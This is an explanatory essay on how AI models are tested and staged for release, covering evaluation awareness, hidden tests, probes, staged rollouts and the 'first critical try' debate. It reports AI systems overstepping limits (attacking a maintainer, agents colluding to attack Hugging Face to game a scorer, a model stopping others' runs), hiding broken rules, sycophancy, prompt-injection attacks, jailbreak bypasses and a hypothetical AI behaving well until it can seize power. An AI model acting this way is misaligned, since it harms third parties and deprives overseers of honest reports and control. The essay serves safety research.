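The model also reasoned poorly when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real. It often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of faulty argument across the models they tested, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favored whatever conclusions let the model finish its task.

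The replay is strong evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked information. Evaluators should therefore not accept the model's statement that nothing was real as an excuse for misconduct in a simulation, since it wrote the same about a real person in the original incident.

However, the replay does not rule out that recognizing a test changes how Mythos 5 behaves. Every replay took place in a simulation, so the researchers had no real attacks to compare them with. They changed what the model read, but could not be sure what it took to be true while it worked, and its answers to separate questions may not settle that. They also started in the middle of an attack, so the result measures how hard it was to stop the model and does not show how often it would start an attack.

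A model that recognizes a fake environment may take more liberties because nobody can get hurt, while one that recognizes a test of its own conduct may behave better than usual. The replay dealt only with the belief that the target was fake.

### Why a clean record may only mean there was no opportunity

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main obstacle given in its reasoning. The Opus and Mythos models are versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

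| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
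| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same clean record, but GPT-5.5 stopped mainly because it found no workable way to attack. With better tools, an easier target or more skill, it might have gone ahead. Anyone who relies on a clean record should therefore find out why the model did not attack, although a model's written reasons are not always its real ones.

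Mythos 5.1 appears to have improved enormously on Mythos 5, but the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or better recognition of tests explains the change. Both could have contributed, and their effects cannot be separated using the 100 exercises.

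Some opportunities for worrying behavior come up only in real work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, before its own staff began using it widely as an agent. The most worrying behavior emerged only later, while Anthropic was monitoring that use. Such behavior can develop during long tasks connected to many other systems, and a one-day review leaves little time for those.

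Attackers also wait until there is something to gain. Suppose it would cost a fraudster $5,000 to work out how to trick the refund agent. At $50 a refund, the trick has to work 100 times to pay for itself. The shop's limit of $1,000 a night allows only 20 refunds before a clerk looks at them, so the fraudster will probably not bother. If the shop removes the limit, the fraudster could make a profit in one night. Years of honest customers under the old limit would be poor evidence of how the agent will fare without it.

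Before removing the limit, the shop could learn more by paying skilled people to attack the agent. Their reward for success should be close to what a real thief could make, or they may give up sooner than a thief would.

### Tests made from real work

Testers can make a test harder for a model to recognize by building it from real conversations. Li and colleagues describe one such method, which Williams, Raymond and Carroll of OpenAI proposed in 2025. The tester takes a real conversation, removes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement, so everything before the replacement comes from real use.

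The method leaves some traces. Li and colleagues found that every model they asked rated conversations involving Claude models as more like real use, whatever the subject, even after they removed and regenerated up to nine messages. A conversation partly written by an older or different model may therefore seem slightly off to the new one. Nobody has shown that models use this as a clue, but Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the same model family where possible.

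An agent is harder to fool than a chatbot, because the tester also has to imitate the websites, files and programs the agent uses. In the 100 hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other models in less than 10%. The existing simulations were not good enough for GPT-6 Astra, and AISI is working on more realistic ones.

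Clues can also come from sources other than simulated websites. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent running in a sealed-off part of its research platform had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators, despite measures to prevent this.

Models also sometimes mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that models described their situation as a simulation in 0.76% of real work inside the company, or about one task in 130. Models therefore already treat some real tasks the way they treat simulated ones.

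### Trials without warning

A tester can also hide a few tests among real tasks. The shop might add invented complaints to the agent's nightly queue and block any payment that results.

The advantage is that tests become rare. Suppose 1% of the agent's tasks are tests, and it again recognizes 80% of them and mistakes 20% of real tasks for tests. Out of 10,000 tasks, it would suspect 80 of the 100 tests and 1,980 of the 9,900 real tasks. Only about 4% of its suspicions would be right. An agent that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would also behave well on 20% of its real tasks.

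An AI system could still misbehave on the tasks that look most genuine, so hidden tests have to look at least as genuine as those tasks. The tests also have to be safe. A shop can block a fake refund, but nobody should let an agent attack a real company to see whether it would.

Some of the clearest evidence has come from accidents in which an AI system was told that real conditions were simulated. Anthropic described four incidents during cybersecurity tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access but, because of a setup error, was on the real internet. Anthropic scanned its records for similar cases and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged, but found no others as serious. These accidents show that what an AI does in a supposed test can affect real people, but not how Claude would have acted if it had been told the truth, which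 is what a trial without warning would try to measure.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They can use a probe, a simple statistical tool trained on examples, to look for a pattern that separates tests from real use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work in which such probes succeeded. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also found an internal distinction between tests and real use in every model it studied.

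A probe alone does not prove that the distinction affects behavior. Tests tend to be tidier than real requests, and the probe may only be detecting tidiness. Steering gives better evidence. Researchers strengthen or weaken the pattern while the model works, then see whether its behavior changes. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* describes one such experiment, in which steering changed how often models complied with harmful requests.

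Developers have started to use evidence from inside their models before release. The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic audited Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 using a method that turns activations into readable text. Failure First, summarizing Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos Preview, reports that the model recognized tests without saying so at a rate of about 29%. Someone reading only the model's written reasoning would have missed those cases.

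Steering could in principle show how a model acts when it has no internal signal that it is being tested. But a change large enough to suppress that signal may also disturb other things in the model, so the steered model might not act like the one people use. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which the shop lacks because it rents its model from a developer. The shop would have to rely on the developer's own results or on an outside evaluator given access by the developer.

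## How do AI developers stage releases, and have the stages changed decisions?

Before the shop can rent a model, the developer has usually tested it with its own staff, and often with outside partners or a small share of its customers. These stages have changed some decisions. But one bad update passed its small trial, and the developer released it to everyone before withdrawing it.

Developers use about six kinds of stage and often combine them.

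| Stage | Who bears most of the risk | What it can add to laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer | Long, messy tasks on real systems |
| Selected partners | Organizations the developer has vetted | Expert use on work that matters to them |
| Small pilot | Volunteers, or a sample of users | Ordinary requests and users' opinions |
| Paid tier | Customers on certain plans | The same, on a larger scale |
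| Wider permissions | Existing users | What the system does when it no longer has to ask |
| General release | Anyone, including people who never use it | Rare failures and determined attackers |

### GPT-2, one size at a time

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version, partly because it feared people would use it to write fake news. MIT Technology Review reports that OpenAI began to call this a "staged release" only in May, so the plan came after the decision to withhold the full version.

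OpenAI released four versions in nine months, each with a different number of parameters, or weights. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three largest versions.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Not given |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
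| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

In August OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the half-size version could change this. Four partner research organizations were studying the full model for OpenAI. One of them, a center on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the versions it had already released.

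The credibility scores made OpenAI more willing to release the full model, because its text was barely more convincing than the half-size model's. This was a sensible use of a stage. If the half-size model had done little harm and the full model was only slightly better at producing convincing text, the full model would probably do little harm too.

Detection went less well. In August OpenAI thought a practical detector of machine-written text would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. By November its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. As with the sepsis alerts, false alarms can outnumber correct ones when the target is rare. If one article in 100 is machine-written and a detector classifies both kinds correctly 95% of the time, 16% of the articles it flags would be machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, about 91% would be.

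OpenAI agreed that 95% was too low for the detector to work alone, but still released the full GPT-2 model. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported the release on 5 November.

The stages therefore slowed the release and produced some useful research, but the outcome was what OpenAI had planned. Withholding the model was also becoming less useful, because by August more than five groups had told OpenAI they had replicated GPT-2, and other organizations released larger models before November. OpenAI kept to its schedule partly to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

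OpenAI could pause between versions but could not withdraw one after release, because anyone could download and copy it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, so a mistake at any one stage does less harm.

### An update that passed because people liked it

OpenAI needed that option in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks it had gone through:

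- **Automated tests** of skills such as math, coding and conversation generally looked good.
- **Safety tests**, which could block a launch, mostly covered malicious users and dangerous topics. None of the tests before launch tracked flattery.
- **An A/B test** gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like it.
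- **Expert testers** talked to the model at length, and some thought it felt slightly off.

OpenAI had to choose between the numbers and the testers' impressions. It went with the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision.

A bigger A/B test would not have helped, because the test measured whether people liked the answers, and flattery makes people like answers more. Suppose the shop judged its refund agent by asking customers whether they were happy with its decisions. An agent that approved every claim would score highly, and a larger survey would only make the shop more confident in a bad agent.

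OpenAI mistakenly relied on users' approval to check the update, and the same mistake in training may have helped cause the problem. The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably pushed it toward agreeing with users.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and watched how people used the new version over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. In effect, OpenAI found the fault at the general release stage. Restoring the old version could not undo anything that users had already done on the model's advice.

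In response to this failure, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. It also added tests for flattery and planned an optional "alpha" stage for some updates, in which volunteers would give direct feedback. Volunteers who explain what bothers them are more likely to expose this kind of fault than a count of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

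### From 1,000 browsers to every paid plan

Anthropic began with a smaller release for an agent that can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms in a person's web browser. The main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them. In one of Anthropic's tests, a fake message from an employer asked for emails to be deleted, and Claude deleted the user's emails without checking.

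Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports results for 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. New defenses reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 23.6% to 11.2%. Anthropic considered this still too high for a general release but low enough for a pilot with 1,000 volunteers. It needed the pilot because its own tests could not reproduce everything that people do in a browser or that attackers try.

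The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate", which is a fair description for an agent acting alone. If each attempt has an 11.2% chance of succeeding and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once.

Anthropic measured that rate in an experimental mode, which it did not recommend, in which Claude acted without asking. To limit the damage, Anthropic also normally had Claude ask before buying or publishing anything, blocked it from financial sites, and looked for testers whose computers were not used for safety-critical work.

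The table combines dates from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) with the attack rates the company announced at each step. Max is one of its more expensive plans.

| Date | Who could use it | Successful attacks, with defenses |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max users | 11.2% |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max users | No new figure in the release notes |
| 29 September 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | No new figure in the release notes |
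| 24 November 2025 | All Max users | About 1%, on a different test |
| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans, as a beta | No new figure in the release notes |
| 2026 | All paid plans, as a finished product | 0% to 0.3% for the newest models, on a harder test |

The November step has the clearest link between evidence and decision. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* says that better defenses informed the move from pilot to beta, but that a 1% attack success rate is still a meaningful risk.

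That 1% depended partly on how good the attackers were. By 2026 the newest models were blocking every attack in Anthropic's original test, so the company switched to a harder one with attacks from professional testers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that 16.7% of the new attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, with the strongest defenses of November 2025 in place. The rate was higher because the attacks were better, not because the model had become worse, and real attackers can improve too.

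Anthropic also widened the agent's permissions as it added users. On 24 November it opened the agent to all Max users, let them approve a whole plan at once instead of each step, added scheduled tasks, and offered a new model. The shop would do better to make such changes one at a time. By the general release, Claude could act without approval by default, with a second AI system checking each action against the user's request.

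The pilot probably made the agent safer, because Anthropic adds attacks that it sees in real use to its training examples. But all the published rates come from staged attacks. Anthropic's announcements do not include how many pilot users faced a real attack or how many of those attacks worked, and only a pilot could supply those figures.

### Mythos: staff, partners, then the public

Anthropic was more careful in releasing Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. In 2026, it released the model to three groups of users in turn.

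Anthropic reviewed the model for 24 hours before internal use, its first review of that kind. About a dozen sets of checks ran at once. In one, the model received a week's worth of real coding requests from Anthropic's staff. In another, security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights. The reviewers recommended going ahead, and wide internal use began on 24 February.

Anthropic then counted a few dozen significant incidents during that use, nearly all with early versions. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single test run, it stopped every similar run on the server, including other people's, despite warnings to be careful. In a few cases, the model broke a rule and then tried to hide it.

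The review missed the worst of this behavior. It was short and involved only a small group of testers, and the incidents were rare. Attempts to hide a broken rule occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. Even at that rate, a review of 10,000 interactions would have less than a 10% chance of including one.

Internal use led Anthropic to change the model and its advice to users. Anthropic adjusted the training several times because of these incidents and found no equally severe misbehavior in the final version. It still urged outside users not to deploy the model where a reckless action could cause damage that is hard to reverse.

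Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was its best-behaved model so far and probably also its riskiest. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up more dangerous mountains. Any staged release has this problem, because a good record at one stage leads people to give the system more freedom at the next. Each failure can then do more harm, so the overall risk can rise even as failures become rarer.

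In April Anthropic gave the model to about 50 partner organizations to find flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the first partners. The partners soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 more organizations.

NASA flew Deep Space 1's thruster to learn about it, but Anthropic gave its partners early access mainly so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Those repairs would make the next stage less dangerous even if nobody learned anything new about the model. But early access reduces the danger only from flaws that somebody fixes, and Anthropic reported that checking and patching flaws had become the bottleneck.

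On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-level model, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered existing safeguards insufficient. Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and send them to a weaker model. Anthropic kept a version with fewer restrictions, Mythos 5, for its partners.

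Anthropic based its confidence partly on a contest that paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards. In over 1,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. By the rule of three, that result excludes only a universal jailbreak that similar testers would find in less than about 330 hours on average. A thousand equally skilled attackers could together put in 330 hours in 20 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute had also made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a short test.

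Anthropic expected someone to find such a jailbreak eventually. Besides relying on the contest, it aimed to make the search slow and expensive enough that it could catch attackers before they succeeded.

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop the safeguards a general release would need, but only a week later it judged them strong enough. Testing had been under way for weeks, so Anthropic may have meant only that the safeguards were not finished. Even so, nobody outside the company could have predicted the release date from a published standard.

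### A recall after three days

On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government's order to suspend access to the model followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed its safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. For one flaw, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that nearly all releases of advanced models would stop if every developer had to recall a product over such a narrow jailbreak.

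This account comes mostly from Anthropic, which had a lot to lose from the recall. If its tests of the weaker models are right, the jailbreak added little danger. The jailbreak was still a reasonable warning about the safeguards, because someone outside the company had found a gap within days.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change and described two weeks of work with Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests. The recall also changed the stages for later models, because Anthropic promised to give the government more access to powerful models and their safeguards before future releases.

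### A test that harmed somebody else

So far, each stage has exposed more people to the system than the one before. But tests before any release can also be dangerous, and one in July 2026 did more harm than many releases.

To measure its models' hacking skills, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated with one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

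Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks, and they started looking for ways to cheat. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Agents joined in even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assignment. This resembles the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured, except that these agents attacked a real company.

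METR's evidence is unusually direct because its team read the agents' messages and reasoning. But the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and METR describes those agents as often unreliable. METR did not investigate earlier incidents or what the agents under investigation later did to OpenAI's own systems.

Two earlier warnings involved the piece of shared software that the agents later used to break out. OpenAI dates unexpected communication between agents to May, and an outage that agents caused to early July.

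If Deep Space 1 had failed completely, NASA would have lost only its own spacecraft. Hugging Face, however, had never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Testing a dangerous ability is low-stakes only if the barriers around the test hold, and testing hacking ability also tests those barriers.

A developer may not notice a failure at once. Claude reached the real internet in four incidents during hacking tests. Anthropic missed one of them when it first searched about 141,000 transcripts, and found it in August, seven months after it happened. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published by Anthropic, attributes the incidents to both poor operational security and the models' own conduct.

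Developers should therefore decide in advance what must be true before a dangerous test begins and what result would allow a release. At a minimum, someone should try to break the isolation before the test starts, and someone who can stop every agent at once should watch the test.

### Dates, prices and written criteria

Developers can stage a release by date, by subscription price or by whether set conditions have been met, and outsiders can't always tell which. OpenAI released its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers on its more expensive plans in September 2026 and to $20 subscribers in December. That order alone is not evidence that the first group's experience affected the second release. Companies also use tiers to manage demand. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it included the model in its subscriptions for only two weeks because it was unsure how much computing capacity it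 would need.

A release is conditional only if some result would have stopped it. NASA and JPL wrote down four success criteria before Deep Space 1 flew, with dates and named technologies. The AI cases here were looser:

| Release | Condition announced beforehand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Full GPT-2 | A partner's findings or misuse could change the plan | Released as planned |
| GPT-4o update | Safety tests could block it, but tests of flattery did not exist | Released, then withdrawn |
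| Claude in the browser | Attack rates had to get "much closer to zero" | Expanded twice before Anthropic announced a lower rate |
| Fable 5 | Safeguards had to prevent misuse reliably | Released, suspended by government order, then restored |

None of these conditions included a number. A vague condition loses the main benefit of setting a pass mark in advance, at a time when the developer is eager to release. A number is not always better, though, since the browser agent's 1% depended on the test.

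The largest developers do have written frameworks for the most severe risks. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required adequate safeguards before releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area, and also during development if the capability was "Critical". The September 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework called for a review of the safety case before the external launch of a model that reached a critical capability level, and before some large internal deployments of such models.

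Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to work similarly. The company had to decide whether each model had crossed a threshold that required a particular level of protection. Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, keeps a list of thresholds but puts more weight on an overall judgment of risk, which Anthropic publishes in regular reports. If a new model is significantly more capable than those in the last report, Anthropic must publish an explanation of how the model changes that judgment.

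A good argument for this change is that Mythos Preview got top marks on many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so they could no longer show how far its abilities went. The company had to rely more on trends and on its employees' impressions. But this makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company kept its own rules. Even a simple rule about timing can lead to a dispute. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company was late with the explanation its policy required.

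The frameworks had little influence on several of the decisions described here. Mythos Preview was the most cautious release of the year, but Anthropic states that its policy did not require the restrictions. OpenAI's framework covers severe harms such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it did not apply to the GPT-4o update, where the problem was flattery. The frameworks also focus mainly on what a model can do and how well its developer protects it, and much less on what results a pilot must produce before more people get access.

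Developers also need criteria for withdrawing a model. When the Amazon report appeared, there was no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be before a government or a company should act. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would probably score low on the first point, if Anthropic's account of it is right.

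The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts some conditions on trials into law. It provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a developer tests a system under a public authority's supervision before selling it. The Act also allows trials of certain high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, in real conditions outside a sandbox. An authority must approve the plan, and the people affected must generally give informed consent. The trial can last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to six more. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, which is close to a legal definition of a low-stakes stage.

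## Can any low-stakes trial stand in for the first high-stakes use?

Some uses of AI can't meet the EU's condition that people be able to reverse the AI's decisions. The refund shop can come close by limiting what its agent can spend. But some researchers argue that for AI much more capable than people, no earlier trial could adequately stand in for the first high-stakes use.

### The first critical try

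Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the AI safety research institute MIRI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that developers can learn a lot from weaker systems before the "first critical try", but can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone. The first critical try is the first time anyone runs an AI that could do this if its goals were wrong.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, expanded the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Steven Adler's review quotes its central passage, which describes a gap between "before" and "after" in AI development. Before the gap, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. After it, AI is a superintelligence, better than every human at almost every mental task, and would succeed if it tried to kill people. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas "need to work after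 the gap, on the first try".

The book compares this with launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, adds that a space agency can at least replace a lost probe with a few years' work and hundreds of millions of dollars.

The argument has five premises:

1. Someone will build AI that could overpower humanity if it tried.
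2. If it succeeded, nobody could correct the mistake.
3. Until then, developers can test their methods only on AI that could not succeed.
4. Methods that work on the weaker AI will probably fail on the stronger AI.
5. If they fail, the stronger AI will try to overpower people.

Premises 1 to 3 show only that there will be a first critical try. The conclusion that this try will probably end in disaster also depends on premises 4 and 5. None of the five premises requires AI to improve suddenly or a single AI to act alone.

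Premise 3 is true almost by definition, since a test on AI that could overpower everyone would itself be the critical try. Premise 1 depends partly on competition. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that one careful company could not solve the problem by stopping at weak AI, because about five others would gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the leader. The book's proposed international treaty to restrict superintelligence research would work by making premise 1 false.

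Most of the dispute is about premises 4 and 5. Clara Collier complains in *More Was Possible* that the book does not fully explain its premises. According to Lawfare, the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before the first superhuman system.

A simple formula shows how much depends on the answers:

risk = (1 − c) × a

Here c is the chance that developers' methods carry over to the stronger AI, and a is the chance that the AI overpowers people if the methods fail to carry over. If a is 80%, the risk is 64% when c is 20% and 4% when c is 95%. A 4% failure rate would be good for space probes, but it is a terrible risk to take with everyone's life. Adler considers even 1% or 2% an outlandish risk to accept. So a person can reject the book's claim that disaster is nearly certain and still think the first critical try is far too dangerous.

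### Why good behavior might not last

A discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* quotes the book's online material, which asks readers to imagine choosing a dictator. They could first make a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could still throw him out, so his good conduct would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

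An AI that wanted power might behave well until it had a real chance of seizing it, just as a fraudster ignores a refund agent that can approve only small amounts.

Developers could try to make a weaker AI believe it had that chance. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers would need to know what a superintelligence would be "thinking" when the chance was real, and that this knowledge would depend on an untested theory of how AI minds change as they grow. The researchers who replayed Mythos 5's attack faced a smaller version of this problem because they could not be sure what the model believed.

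Some problems may also appear only in more capable AI. *AGI Ruin* gives the example of an AI that looks well-behaved in order to deceive its developers. If this problem appears about as early as the typical one, about half of all alignment problems will appear after it. Anthropic has already caught early versions of Mythos Preview trying to hide that they had broken rules, so by this reasoning about half may still be to come. But if deception is one of the last problems to emerge, developers have already seen most of them.

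Developers can try to produce future problems in the laboratory before they arise in use. This is enough only if they predict every dangerous problem, reproduce each one realistically, and find solutions that also work on the real versions. Solutions can fail to carry over even with today's models, as Anthropic found when it trained Claude on scenarios like those in its blackmail test.

### Two lost probes

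Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, restated the argument in May with two examples from NASA.

The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to wear out. Its designers had made it able to accept new software by radio in case of trouble. In November 1982 controllers sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

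Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators thought that fuel and oxidizer had probably leaked past a valve and collected in the pipes during the 11-month flight, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the chemistry and had experience from earlier probes, but it had not reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

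Viking 1 is the more useful example for AI. Developers often rely on being able to retrain a model or switch it off, but the loss of Viking 1 shows that a correction system can also fail. The managers of Deep Space 1 were wary of the same danger when they refused to send the Remote Agent a hastily written patch.

However, neither the two failures nor Dawn's success is enough to estimate a failure rate. Having only one chance also doesn't make failure likely. Yudkowsky's third example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany bypassed in 1940 by attacking through the Ardennes forest. One reader pointed out that Germany also had only one chance, and its plan worked.

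Yudkowsky's case for pessimism therefore depends mainly on how poorly people understand AI. Yudkowsky writes that space engineers succeed more often than not because they attempt only projects that known science strongly suggests will work. They would refuse to design a contagious virus that safely reverses aging, because no such science exists for it. Yudkowsky thinks building superintelligence is more like designing that virus than building a space probe.

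### One critical try or several?

Replies to Yudkowsky's 2026 essay mostly accept that there will be a critical try, but disagree about how much developers can learn before it. The discussion quotes an earlier complaint by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, that Yudkowsky often blurs the claim that developers must succeed on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier failures. Yudkowsky explicitly rejects the second claim in the essay. He thinks developers will learn something, but not enough.

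In a more detailed reply, Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, argued that each new level of AI ability brings some chance of an irreversible catastrophe, and that work with weaker AI can substantially reduce that chance. This work includes researching alignment, repairing the world's defenses, and getting AI to help with both. In his account, the process ends either in a catastrophe or in AI that can safely take over the work of keeping later AI safe.

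Suppose there are five dangerous levels, each with a 10% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is:

1 − 0.9^5 = 41%

If preparation cuts the chance of failure at each level to 2%, the total chance falls to about 10%. This model is better than a single leap because it makes the value of preparation measurable. It also shows that surviving one critical try is not enough. But neither Marks nor Yudkowsky has evidence to establish the percentages, and as another reader noted, the 2026 essay does not settle how much carries over from weak AI to strong AI.

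### A series of small steps

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) describes how the company changed its mind on this question. OpenAI once expected a sudden jump from AI that solved toy problems to AI that changed the world. It thought the only way to prepare was to treat weak systems as if they were dangerous, which is partly why it held back GPT-2. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make each one safe is to learn from the one before.

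OpenAI adds several layers of defense, including safety training, monitoring and information security, so that a disaster would require all of them to fail. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might test it only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model made instead of the model itself. OpenAI admits that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

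An alignment researcher in the discussion of *A non-review* expects failures of growing size long before one could kill everyone, because AI capabilities would increase in small steps. If the length of task that AI can handle quadruples every year, a developer that releases a model every three months increases it by only about 41% each time. An AI with hidden goals would have to conceal them perfectly through many such releases while still making mistakes at everything else.

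The main objection is that behavior can change abruptly even when ability grows smoothly. Imagine an AI that will try to seize power only if it has at least a 95% chance of success. Over four versions, its chance rises from 60% to 80%, then 94%, then 96%. It behaves well in the first three versions and tries to seize power in the fourth. People could have learned a great deal from its earlier mistakes without ever testing what it would do once its chance of success reached 95%.

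But this AI has to be unusually patient, and it must expect its successors to share its goals. If it expected the developer to replace it with an AI that had different goals, it would have nothing to gain by waiting, so it might attack with only a 10% chance of success. The attack would probably fail and give people a warning.

The incidents of 2026 support the idea that warnings will come, since Mythos 5 and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face misbehaved before they were powerful enough to get away with it. The incidents are less encouraging about how people respond to warnings, because the attack on Hugging Face came after two earlier ones. They also don't rule out an AI that waits until it is powerful enough to misbehave, because its record until then would look just like that of a well-behaved AI.

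### Will slow adoption leave time to learn?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), offer a different reason to expect time to correct mistakes. They think AI, like electricity, will change the world only as fast as people and institutions can adapt to it, and that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are most serious.

Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into stages. In the first, AI gains a new ability, as it did with language models. Companies then turn the ability into products, such as AI code editors. A few people try these, for example to build simple apps, and eventually others change how they work. Each stage takes time and gives people a chance to find problems.

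Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from failures that nobody can predict in detail. They argue that drastic measures to stop superintelligence would make things worse.

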